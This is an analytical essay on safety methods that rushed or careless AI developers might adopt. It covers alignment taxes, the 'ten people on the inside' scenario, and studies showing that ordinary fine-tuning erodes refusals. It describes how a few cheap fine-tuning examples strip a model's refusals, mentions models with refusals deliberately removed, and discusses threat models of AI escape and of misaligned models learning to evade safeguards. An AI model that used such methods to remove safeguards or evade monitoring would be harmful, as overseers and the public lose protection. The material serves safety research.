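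A widely used safety method can create a shared weakness. If every developer used the same filter, one way around it would work against all of them. Anderson and Moore note that cyberattacks often exploit a flaw in a system many firms use, which is one reason insurers are reluctant to cover them. An insurer can pay for a few unrelated break-ins each year but not for thousands on the same day.

In most cases, a shared failure of this kind would only return developers to where they were before they adopted the method. The simple method would be worse than nothing only if it caused harm itself. In the original example, it would lose its advantage over working on the leader if it had a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that caused a catastrophe by itself. That seems unlikely for a filter or a set of safety examples. It is less far-fetched for an AI system that many companies use to monitor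 their other AI systems, because the monitor might have access to all of them.

### How long defenders have

The followers' risk could be 2% instead of 10% even if they were no more careful. The same careless release does less damage if defenders have already repaired vulnerable software or stockpiled vaccines. How much defenders can do depends on how long it takes for a capability to spread to everyone else after a leader first develops it.

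In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Keeping a dangerous capability from ever spreading would require increasing surveillance and become less effective over time. Toner prefers to delay the spread and use that time to prepare.

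For hacking, a lag of six to seven months might seem long enough for defenders to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, in April 2026, and defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and fix flaws in their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a head start of a few weeks might have been enough.

Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The useful buffer therefore ends when users install the repair, which may never happen on neglected machines. Some people called a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about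 open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real. Emergency responders were under strain, but Lambert's best guess is that patching the internet had sped up.

Biological defences take much longer. Vaccines must be developed and manufactured, and governments have to build disease surveillance and buy protective equipment. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that countries must start this work before the dangerous models exist. If preparation takes two years and starts only when the leader builds such a model, and followers catch up after six months, the public faces the danger for eighteen months before the full defence is ready. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

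Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by slowing the general release of a capability and by forecasting it earlier so that preparation can start sooner. Followers can help slow release, as Z.ai did when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Waiting is also an unusually simple safety measure for a careless developer because it needs no specialists, although the developer loses customers by doing it.

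Preparation works no matter which developer was careless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that efforts to stop a capability from spreading rely on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a crucial complement to changing the models. Defences against a pandemic would also help against natural diseases, so governments would not waste all the money if the AI threat turned out smaller than they feared.

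### Loss of control, misuse and everyday harm

For loss of control, the leader accounts for almost all the danger at first. A system has to be very capable before people can't stop it, and the leader by definition builds such a system first. The risk from followers then rises as they catch up, unless the leader's systems can by then help contain theirs. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI at roughly human level could produce an enormous amount of safety research, because companies could run so many copies at once. If that is right, a six-month lag may be enough, though that is far too short for building vaccine factories. But the research would come from systems that nobody can yet fully trust. Toner is fairly hopeful about adapting to misuse but much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people, since humanity has no experience with them.

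For deliberate misuse, the least protected model that is capable enough for the task matters most. The worked example overstates the benefit of leader-only methods here because it treats the developers' risks as independent. If the leader's model refuses to help a criminal, they can try a follower's, so some of the risk moves to other models instead of disappearing. The leader's safeguards are still useful while no other model has the dangerous capability. They protect this buffer period, which for hacking may give defenders half a year to act. After that, they prevent only attacks by people who don't try another model.

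Uneven adoption weakens the simple method in the same way. This supports Gleave's call to protect every model above a fixed level of danger, and Varian reaches a similar conclusion about the law. In weakest-link cases, making one party pay for all the damage doesn't generally produce the right amount of care, so courts have to set a standard of due care and make whoever falls below it pay. That standard is easier to defend if a three-person company can meet it, which is another reason to develop methods that such a company can use.

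Everyday harm depends on how many people use each product as well as on how careful its developer is. Suppose the leader handles 80% of all requests and causes one serious harm per million, while the followers handle 20% and cause four per million. Out of a hundred million requests, each group's products cause 80 harms. A method that halves the harm in either group therefore prevents 40, even though the followers' rate of harm is four times as high. To apply this to real companies, researchers would need to know how much people use each model and how often it harms them. Both are especially hard to measure for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor the copies.

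## What must a method be like before a hurried or unwilling lab will run it?

A simple safety method can prevent more harm than a demanding one, but only if other developers adopt it. Many will refuse if it makes their product worse, costs too much or delays a release. AI researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost, and the extra effort or time spent, in building an aligned model rather than an unaligned one.

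### Three alignment taxes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the burden of aligning a model into three kinds. The performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. The development tax is the money and labour that alignment takes, including researchers, computing power and people to rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time from the end of pretraining until the model is aligned well enough to release. Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, and most of the examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

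Researchers had usually measured the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores. The first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. But a company can't work out what alignment costs it from a few lost points on a translation test, so Leike measures the loss by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model gives worse answers, the company can have it answer each question several times and keep the best one. If the model needs two answers per question to match the unaligned model (best-of-2), its running costs double and the tax is 100%.

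Leike's next example contains a slip. If the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. But the company would have paid for one of those four answers anyway. Only three are extra, so the tax is 30%. When all tasks cost about the same, the formula is

tax = share of tasks × (answers per task − 1)

Leike's multiplication would have given 200% for best-of-2. The slip of ten percentage points doesn't affect the argument, but a difference that size would matter to a company selling access to a model. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in that market, because customers can switch easily.

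The performance tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. GPT-3 had not learned to be helpful, so customers struggled to get good work out of it. But the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model less useful by blocking legitimate requests. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used the competitors. Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways too.

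Leike's rough guess is that the development tax for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that work would have taken about as much effort for a model ten times larger or smaller, which puts small labs at a disadvantage. If alignment adds 10% to the cost of a large model, the same work would double the cost of a model that is ten times cheaper to develop.

The time tax comes from doing many steps in sequence. Leike lists seven: collecting prompts, collecting good example answers, training on them, collecting comparisons between answers, training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. Most steps need some debugging. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but reusing data and code had cut that to about three by the time Leike was writing. Leike warned that this speedup would not last, because developers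 will need different techniques once models do work that people struggle to judge.

### Which tax stops which developer

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, drew a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, and argued that the kind of race determines which one matters. In one scenario, AI improves so suddenly that the first project to reach a certain level wins. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it needs 100 more days. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, the date hardly matters, and developers compete on cost and performance.

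A leading frontier lab in a hurry probably thinks it is in something like the first scenario. If a competitor is six months behind, a three-month alignment process would use up half the lab's lead. The lab has plenty of money, so it might adopt an expensive method that runs alongside other work but reject a cheap one that delays the release.

For a small lab, the development tax is the main obstacle. The lab may have no competitor to worry about, but it has to pay for data, code and expertise before it gets any benefit. Published data and code would lower that cost and also save time, as OpenAI saved time by reusing its own.

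A developer that doesn't care about safety will object to any of the three taxes. A fast follower competing on price is likely to mind the performance tax most, because its customers will notice it.

Companies can accept a much larger performance tax on AI that they use internally, because there they have no customers to lose. Leike imagines using AI to do the alignment research for a new model. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the model, a 1,000% tax would raise the figure to only 11%. The research still has to be fast enough to keep up with the models.

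None of the taxes explains the WizardLM 2 case, in which Microsoft's researchers simply forgot a required test.

### Ten people on the inside

A company may also have people who want a safety measure but have little power over the colleagues who would have to put up with it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on risks from misaligned AI, plans for this situation in *Ten people on the inside*.

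Shlegeris describes four regimes, which differ in how much a developer will do about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI will escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get round the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably stop companies from being this cautious. The "rushed reasonable developer" takes the risk seriously but lacks time. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at applying safety techniques and unwilling to put in much effort. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it thinks would be as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts far greater risks.

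The ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. They worry that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, while the company occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take the risk of such a catastrophe very seriously. Like many startups, it leaves staff fairly free to start things on their own. The ten can introduce safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to let them continue than to fire them.

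Shlegeris concludes that the ten-person team's measures must use little computing power, since the team might have something like 3% of the company's. They also need "low compliance overhead", meaning that other staff can comply with them very easily, because the company will reverse any measure that makes someone else's work harder. The team can still use complicated methods if all the complexity stays inside the team. For instance, it could run an elaborate analysis of the company's records, but could not make every engineer fill in a form before starting a training run.

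Far more people who share the ten employees' concerns will work outside the irresponsible company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to develop exportable methods, which another developer can adopt without the inventors' staff or infrastructure. If the irresponsible company has a clear lead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this work over reducing the risks from their own AI. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on keeping their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at better companies.

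In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that developers might have ten years to invest in safety with strong international cooperation, one to three years with help from the US government, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. In Plan D, the closest to Shlegeris's scenario, a small internal team has limited computing power and almost no support from the company. A method that takes two years to set up would be too slow for most of these situations.

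### Would ten people get anything done?

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety of artificial general intelligence, objected in the comments that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's workflow alone, because companies' production systems are complicated and even getting information from colleagues takes up their time. One reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mainly work on AI the company uses internally. Shah allowed one partial exception, monitoring internal AI use after the fact. This would make some people's work slightly harder, but the team could combine it with analyses the company wants.

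Shah also thought 3% of the computing power was too generous. Ten people are 1% of a research staff of about a thousand, and Shah would give them an even smaller share of the computing power, perhaps 0.3%, because safety work needs less of it than building new models and the company would value the work less. The argument for a larger share was that the ten could justify some projects on other grounds, such as using models to give advice. Another commenter guessed that 3% would be more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, a safety group that never got what the company had pledged.

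Shah didn't consider this disagreement very important, since the team could do useful work with 0.3%. But it matters to anyone designing a method, because a team with only 0.3% can't use a method that needs 3%.

Other commenters doubted that the ten would get that far, because the company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important work into a small secret group. Shah added that teams can fail to share information without anyone planning it, since poor communication is normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. A defender of the scenario agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

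In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Shah explained why changing a large model is difficult. As Wiblin reports, a company has to produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. Shah thinks AI companies do care about safety but can make only a few changes at a time. He therefore advises outsiders to treat the companies as apathetic, and to spell out exactly what change a company should make and why it won't hurt anything else.

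The interview also suggests what a busy company will accept. Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are fairly easy to add. Shah would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved one safety measure by a decent amount without harming three others that seemed likely to suffer. A method that reads the model's internal activity and connects it to the surrounding software is much harder to adopt, because several teams have to cooperate. A method that makes users wait while extra steps run on every answer is also much harder to adopt.

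Shah recommends the simplest method that works, and warns that academic research often favours complicated ones. A researcher may spend months refining a new method and only an afternoon on the simple one used for comparison. The new method's published advantage could then disappear when a company sets up the simple one properly.

Google DeepMind made at least one difficult change when it added probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that this affected many parts of the company's infrastructure. They say the company's safety framework was particularly useful here because it got people working on safeguards well before they needed them. So a company can overcome the difficulty Shah describes, but Google DeepMind had a dedicated safety team and an early start, while the ten people might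 have neither the authority nor the time to make such a change.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris describes these choices more generally with the safety-usefulness trade-off model. The model assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and will do so wherever that adds the most safety. The best combinations of safety and usefulness the developer can achieve form a frontier. A better technique moves the frontier, so that the same loss of usefulness yields more safety. A developer that becomes willing to give up more usefulness moves along the frontier to a safer point.

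In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) derives a frontier like this from the geometry of a model's internal representations. The theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to directions in an abstract space. The tax rate is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the safety direction and the part of the space that holds the capability. At 90 degrees, making the model safer doesn't reduce the capability. At 60 degrees the tax rate is 25%, and at zero degrees it is 100%. If real models work this way, some safety training will make them less capable however skilled the team is. The theory covers only performance, so a method with no tax by this measure could still take months to run.

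An invented example shows how the trade-off model works. A developer has three possible measures:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training | 2% | 6 points |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour and fixing what turns up | 1% | 4 points |
| A long public safety report | 1% | 1 point |

If the developer is willing to give up 2% of usefulness, its best choice is the extra training, which removes 6 points of risk. If researchers halve the loss of usefulness from that training, the developer can add the testing and remove 10 points of risk while still giving up only 2%. It could also remove 10 points without that improvement if staff persuaded management to give up 3%.

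Shlegeris says the model clearly fits a rushed reasonable developer, which wants the same things as its advisers. It can also fit a company that cares less, if its advisers have some direct influence over it. For example, valuable employees could threaten to quit unless the company accepts safety measures up to a certain total cost. They would choose the measures that removed the most risk for that cost and, as employees, could check that the company had carried them out.

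### When the company is trying to satisfy someone else

The model fails when the pressure comes from people who can't tell which measures work, or who have other priorities. In the example, suppose a regulator reads the public report but knows nothing about the training or the testing. The company writes the report and does nothing else, which removes 1 point of risk. Halving the cost of the training doesn't change this, and with a bigger budget the company may just write a longer report.

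Staff can have the same effect as the regulator. If they are angry about AI risk but have not thought much about what would reduce it, the company will try to soothe them. Outside risk assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what that audience will understand. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly by what an inspector can verify, and companies lobby to change the wording.

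A law could instead limit the total risk a company may impose and let the company find the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris doubts this would work. He expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks that governments that believed such a figure would do something far more drastic than set a limit. So if a company persuades a regulator that its risk is below the limit, Shlegeris will almost certainly conclude that the assessment is wrong. His argument depends on the risk being that high. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and if the true risk is low, an honest company could meet a strict limit.

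Shlegeris concludes that researchers should give more attention to methods that outsiders can evaluate and that still work when a company is not sincerely trying to make them work. He now puts more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Shah, who works at a company, has a similar worry about rewarding visible effort. A company could announce that it had spent 1,000 hours studying a model when it had hired contractors for most of those hours and ignored what they said.

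An outside check should therefore measure results. The three-person company that loosened its data filter would satisfy a rule requiring it to filter, but it would have more trouble meeting a rule that its finished model must fail an independent test of knowledge about dangerous biology.

Testing for results also leaves developers free to change their methods, which they may need to do. According to Shah, people a few years ago liked the idea of training models on alignment research so that the models could help with it. Opinion has since moved towards removing that research from the training data, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would now have to break its promise or do something it considered harmful, and would probably break the promise. Shah notes in the full transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*,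 that Anthropic removed or softened many of the commitments in its safety policy.

Companies can also prepare for a test. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, warns that reusing the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. Auditors would need tests the company has not seen. Shah also wants auditors to see individual examples and how the company graded them, because a score of 10 out of 12 means little to an outsider. He is not sure such access is politically achievable now.

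### Requirements for a method, and how preference training measures up

Hurried and unskilled developers also make mistakes, so a method should still do some good when one part of it fails. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, because the plan could fail if any one of them doesn't hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

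Anthropic's essay proposes using about half a dozen imperfect checks, in the hope that a misaligned model can't get past all of them. Suppose each of six checks catches half of all dangerous models, and that their failures are independent. About 1.6% of dangerous models would pass all six. If a careless team skipped two of the checks, about 6% would pass, which is still far better than having no checks. Real checks would miss some of the same models, so the benefit would be smaller.

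The table lists each requirement for a method meant for careless developers, the kind of carelessness it addresses, and how well preference training meets it. Preference training here means Leike's seven-step process, which includes RLHF.

| Requirement | Deals with | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps in sequence | Hurry | Poor: about three months in 2022, even with old data and code to reuse |
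| Low fixed cost, with data and tests supplied | Lack of means | Poor from scratch, much better with published data |
| No loss that customers notice | Lack of concern | Very good for helpfulness, worse for refusals |
| Little work for other teams | Safety staff with little authority | Mixed: adding data is easy, but any change to the weights can have side effects |
| Some benefit if a step fails | Hurry, lack of skill | Mixed: example answers help by themselves, but later steps depend on earlier ones |
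| Results that outsiders can check | Insincere use | Mixed: outsiders can test refusals, but a company can train for the test |
| Active unless someone switches it off | Forgetfulness | Poor: somebody has to choose to run it |

Preference training does badly on several of these requirements, yet every leading company uses some form of it, probably mainly because it improves the product (a negative performance tax). Methods that do this can spread even if they are slow and expensive, at least among companies that can afford them. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested looking for such safety measures, for example ones that improve the main product by catching its failures.

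But the commercial benefit comes mostly from making the model helpful. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons that reward clear, useful answers and none that reward declining to help with a weapon. It has still run preference training correctly, and its customers may prefer the result because the model never refuses them. Gleave hopes that developers will adopt safety methods out of self-interest, as they did with RLHF, but self-interest only gives them a reason to adopt the parts of a method that customers value.

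Adding refusals needs to be so easy that a developer gains almost nothing by leaving them out. A researcher could publish a small set of safety comparisons in the format developers already use, with evidence that they don't make the model worse at coding or cause it to refuse harmless questions. This would fit Shah's description of what busy companies accept, and a small lab could use the set without hiring a specialist. A developer that regards every refusal as a lost sale would still leave it out, unless a customer or regulator tested the finished model.

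## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to safety training, and can one step repair it?

Many small developers skip preference training and fine-tune a model that a larger company has already trained to decline harmful requests. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when the new data are harmless.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an online service. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5.

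Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect. Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. This also made both models more harmful, though to a lesser extent.

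They imagine someone building a chatbot for high-school students who trusts the original safety training and takes no precautions. The chatbot might get better at answering homework questions but stop refusing some harmful requests. The developer would notice only the improvement and see no reason to check the chatbot's safety.

### Why new training disturbs old training

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens safety training. The model may forget its earlier training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. Later researchers have tried to identify the cause more precisely.

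*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several explanations of why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training. According to one, safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. The model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after "Sure". Most examples in an ordinary dataset go straight into an answer, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to open that way whatever the request.

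The first word does seem to carry a lot of information. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at how strongly a model favours "I" over "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. By calculating how each training example would shift that preference, it could identify the examples that did the most damage.

Another explanation is that learning a new task overwrites the safety training. If refusals depend on a small part of the network's weights, and the new task changes the same part, refusals weaken. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this account is contested, because other researchers have found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from those affecting ability. If so, a repair that restores safety may also undo some of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

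Wang and colleagues tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They had already trained some copies on harmful data and another on safety preferences, and recorded which direction each kind of training moved the weights. Dolly moved the weights steadily in the harmful directions and hardly at all in the safe one. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, when the weights were moving fastest. It then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed, so a developer who tested the model early in the run would have had little warning.

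A model may still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning has stopped it from refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on three models that take spoken input. After fine-tuning on harmless recordings picked by a similarity filter, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87%, but the models still detected harmful requests internally. If this holds generally, a repair only has to reconnect detection to refusal, which should be easier than teaching a model from scratch what is harmful.

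The content of the new data seems to affect safety more than the mechanics of training do. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through its own answers to Dolly's questions, the model was even slightly safer than before this training.

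### Why a single safety test misleads

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the loss can be measured reliably. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on Alpaca. They did each run five times, each with a different random seed, which determines chance details of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs on self-written answers, this produced 150 versions. They tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and scored it by the share of requests it fulfilled.

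Fine-tuning on the supplied answers raised the score in every case, but by an unpredictable amount. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on randomness in training and in generating the answers. That is a difference of about 40 requests between models that a developer would regard as identical. Repeating the test on a single model also gave different scores. One model, asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, first produced a reprimand to the user and then xenophobic abuse.

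So a developer who tries two remedies and gets scores of 75% and 80% has learned very little about which is better. A company that only wants a good number to show a customer or regulator could keep repeating the test until it got one. Fraser and colleagues recommend several training runs and several tests of each model, which is a lot of work for a developer who was reluctant to run even one test.

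It is unclear how much safety training Fraser and colleagues' models had to lose. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but gives the names of the versions released before that training. If those versions were used, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind. The scatter in the scores is a problem whichever versions were used.

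### How large the loss is

A larger study, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller average effect. It covered four parameter-efficient methods, which train a small addition to the model and leave the original weights unchanged. These methods are popular because they need much less computing power. Taraghi and colleagues applied them to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using cleaned collections of chat data. They discarded versions that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, which left 235. Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance.

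The effect on safety differed widely between methods. LoRA and IA³, which insert small trainable pieces into the network, tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train a string of artificial "words" placed before the user's text, more often reduced it. The effect also depended on the starting model. Only Gemma had a statistically significant average loss, while Mistral's results varied most. Mistral had the least safety to lose, since it scored 55 before fine-tuning, compared with 94 for Llama.

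This is fairly good news for careless developers. Taraghi and colleagues collected about 50,000 configuration files for Hugging Face models made with parameter-efficient methods, and 96% used LoRA. Most of these developers were therefore using one of the gentler methods, probably because it was the standard choice. But the developers' training data may have been rougher than the study's. ChatGPT wrote the dialogues in one of the study's two chat datasets, and they may have passed on some of its caution. When Taraghi and colleagues trained the same models on programming exercises, overall safety fell compared with the original models, although they found no significant difference between the coding and chat versions.

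Training a model to reason at length before it answers changes the model more. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) examined several such models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. One of them, VibeThinker-3B, which is built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model.

They also compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3, both trained from the same base model. The one trained to reason gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests and the ordinary one to 3.9%, though the two also differed in their data and training goals. OLMo 3's developers published the model at each stage of training, and the ordinary version gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the requests after its first stage, so even the original developers can lose some safety when they keep training.

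Changing a setting can sometimes make a model less safe, even though its weights stay the same. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning the reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes that Latif and colleagues tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the rise was small enough that it might have been chance. A developer who tests a model in one mode and releases it in the other could miss the difference.

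### An audit of public derivatives

These experiments don't show what happens to the models people actually publish. Han and Takahashi (2026) audited some of those in *Safety Direction Adapter*, starting with 2,688 derivatives of four popular small models that they found on Hugging Face in January 2026. They kept the models whose descriptions used words related to fine-tuning or safety, had a language model judge how well each was documented, and picked a varied shortlist by hand. Only 147 of the descriptions documented any safety measures or aims, and those aims could include removing refusals.

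In the final panel, Han and Takahashi compared eight models with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 15 public tests on each and grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100: safety, refusal to help with hacking, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The table shows how far each model's safety and willingness scores were above or below those of the official model.

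| Model | Purpose | Safety | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Untuned base model | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
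| Abliterated | Refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Using programming interfaces | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Compared with Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Instructions, with harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
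| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The Llama group lost 4.9 points of safety on average. But that average includes Llama-3.2-1B, a base model that had not been through Meta's safety training or any fine-tuning. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and one of the seven remaining models improved.

Two more of the Llama models may not belong in the average. Han and Takahashi measured how much each model's weights differed from the Instruct model's in one layer. The difference was 18.3% for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, the same as for the untuned base model, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. These two models were therefore probably fine-tuned from the base model. If so, they had no safety training to lose, and fine-tuning left both safer than the base model. The other five lost an average of only 0.9 points.

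If the maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO made a mistake, it was before fine-tuning, when they chose which version to download, so telling them to fine-tune more gently would be wrong. The two versions have almost the same name and are listed side by side on Hugging Face, so a developer in a hurry could easily take the wrong one.

Average safety in the Qwen group rose by 0.7 points, but individual models moved in opposite directions. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 and became much less willing to answer harmless requests. It seems to have become less willing to answer requests in general, which raises its score on the safety tests. Han and Takahashi also checked four derivatives of each of two larger models. Average safety rose by 1.4 points for the Llama-3.1-8B derivatives and fell by 2.3 for the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives.

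How Han and Takahashi chose their models limits what these averages can show. The panel favours well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most. It also includes models that people made unsafe on purpose, which biases the averages in the opposite direction. Han and Takahashi say that their averages are not an estimate for derivatives in general. The audit has only one or two models of each type, so it can't show whether training on code is riskier than training on conversation. It does show that the effect of publicly available fine-tuning on safety ranges from a large loss to a large apparent gain, and that a developer can't predict the effect from a model's description.

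The audit may also understate how dangerous the models are in use. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. Someone who downloads a derivative and leaves out such instructions might get worse behaviour.

### Remedies during fine-tuning

Seth and colleagues count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing this kind of damage. Researchers have typically tested each method on their own damaged model and scored it in their own way, so the published results are little help in choosing one. SafeTune, a software library, provides a common interface to many of the methods and suggests a starting point, but developers still have to supply whatever their chosen method needs.

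The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer needs a suitable set of examples but no new software, and a few hundred extra examples add little to the cost of training. Latif and colleagues note that in earlier studies, this made models safer but also too quick to refuse harmless requests.

Screening removes damaging examples instead. An ordinary content filter looks for harmful text, so it misses examples that look harmless but weaken refusals. GradShield looks for the damage itself, in these steps:

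1. Fine-tune the model on all the data and run a safety test. If the model passes, stop.
2. If it fails, calculate for each training example how far learning from it would push the original model from "I" towards "Sure" when it sees a harmful request.
3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, using a cut-off that the program estimates from the spread of scores.
4. Fine-tune the original model again on what is left, and test both its safety and its usefulness. If it fails either test, adjust the cut-off and repeat, or give up and reject the data.

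Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring adds 25% to the compute for a typical run of four passes through the data. But if a dataset fails the first test, their procedure trains the model a second time, which more than doubles the total. They also assume that the developer has a reliable safety test, which a careless developer probably doesn't. The scatter that Fraser and colleagues found suggests that a model could pass or fail by luck.

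Safe LoRA adjusts the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights so that they disturb the safety training less. It needs no safety examples, but the developer must have reference copies of the model and add a step to the training software.

Hu and colleagues compared these remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mixed 1,000 examples of summarising conversations with 100 harmful examples of three kinds. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

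| Remedy | Openly harmful answers | Milder toxic conversations | Examples that teach obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| Llama Guard, a content filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

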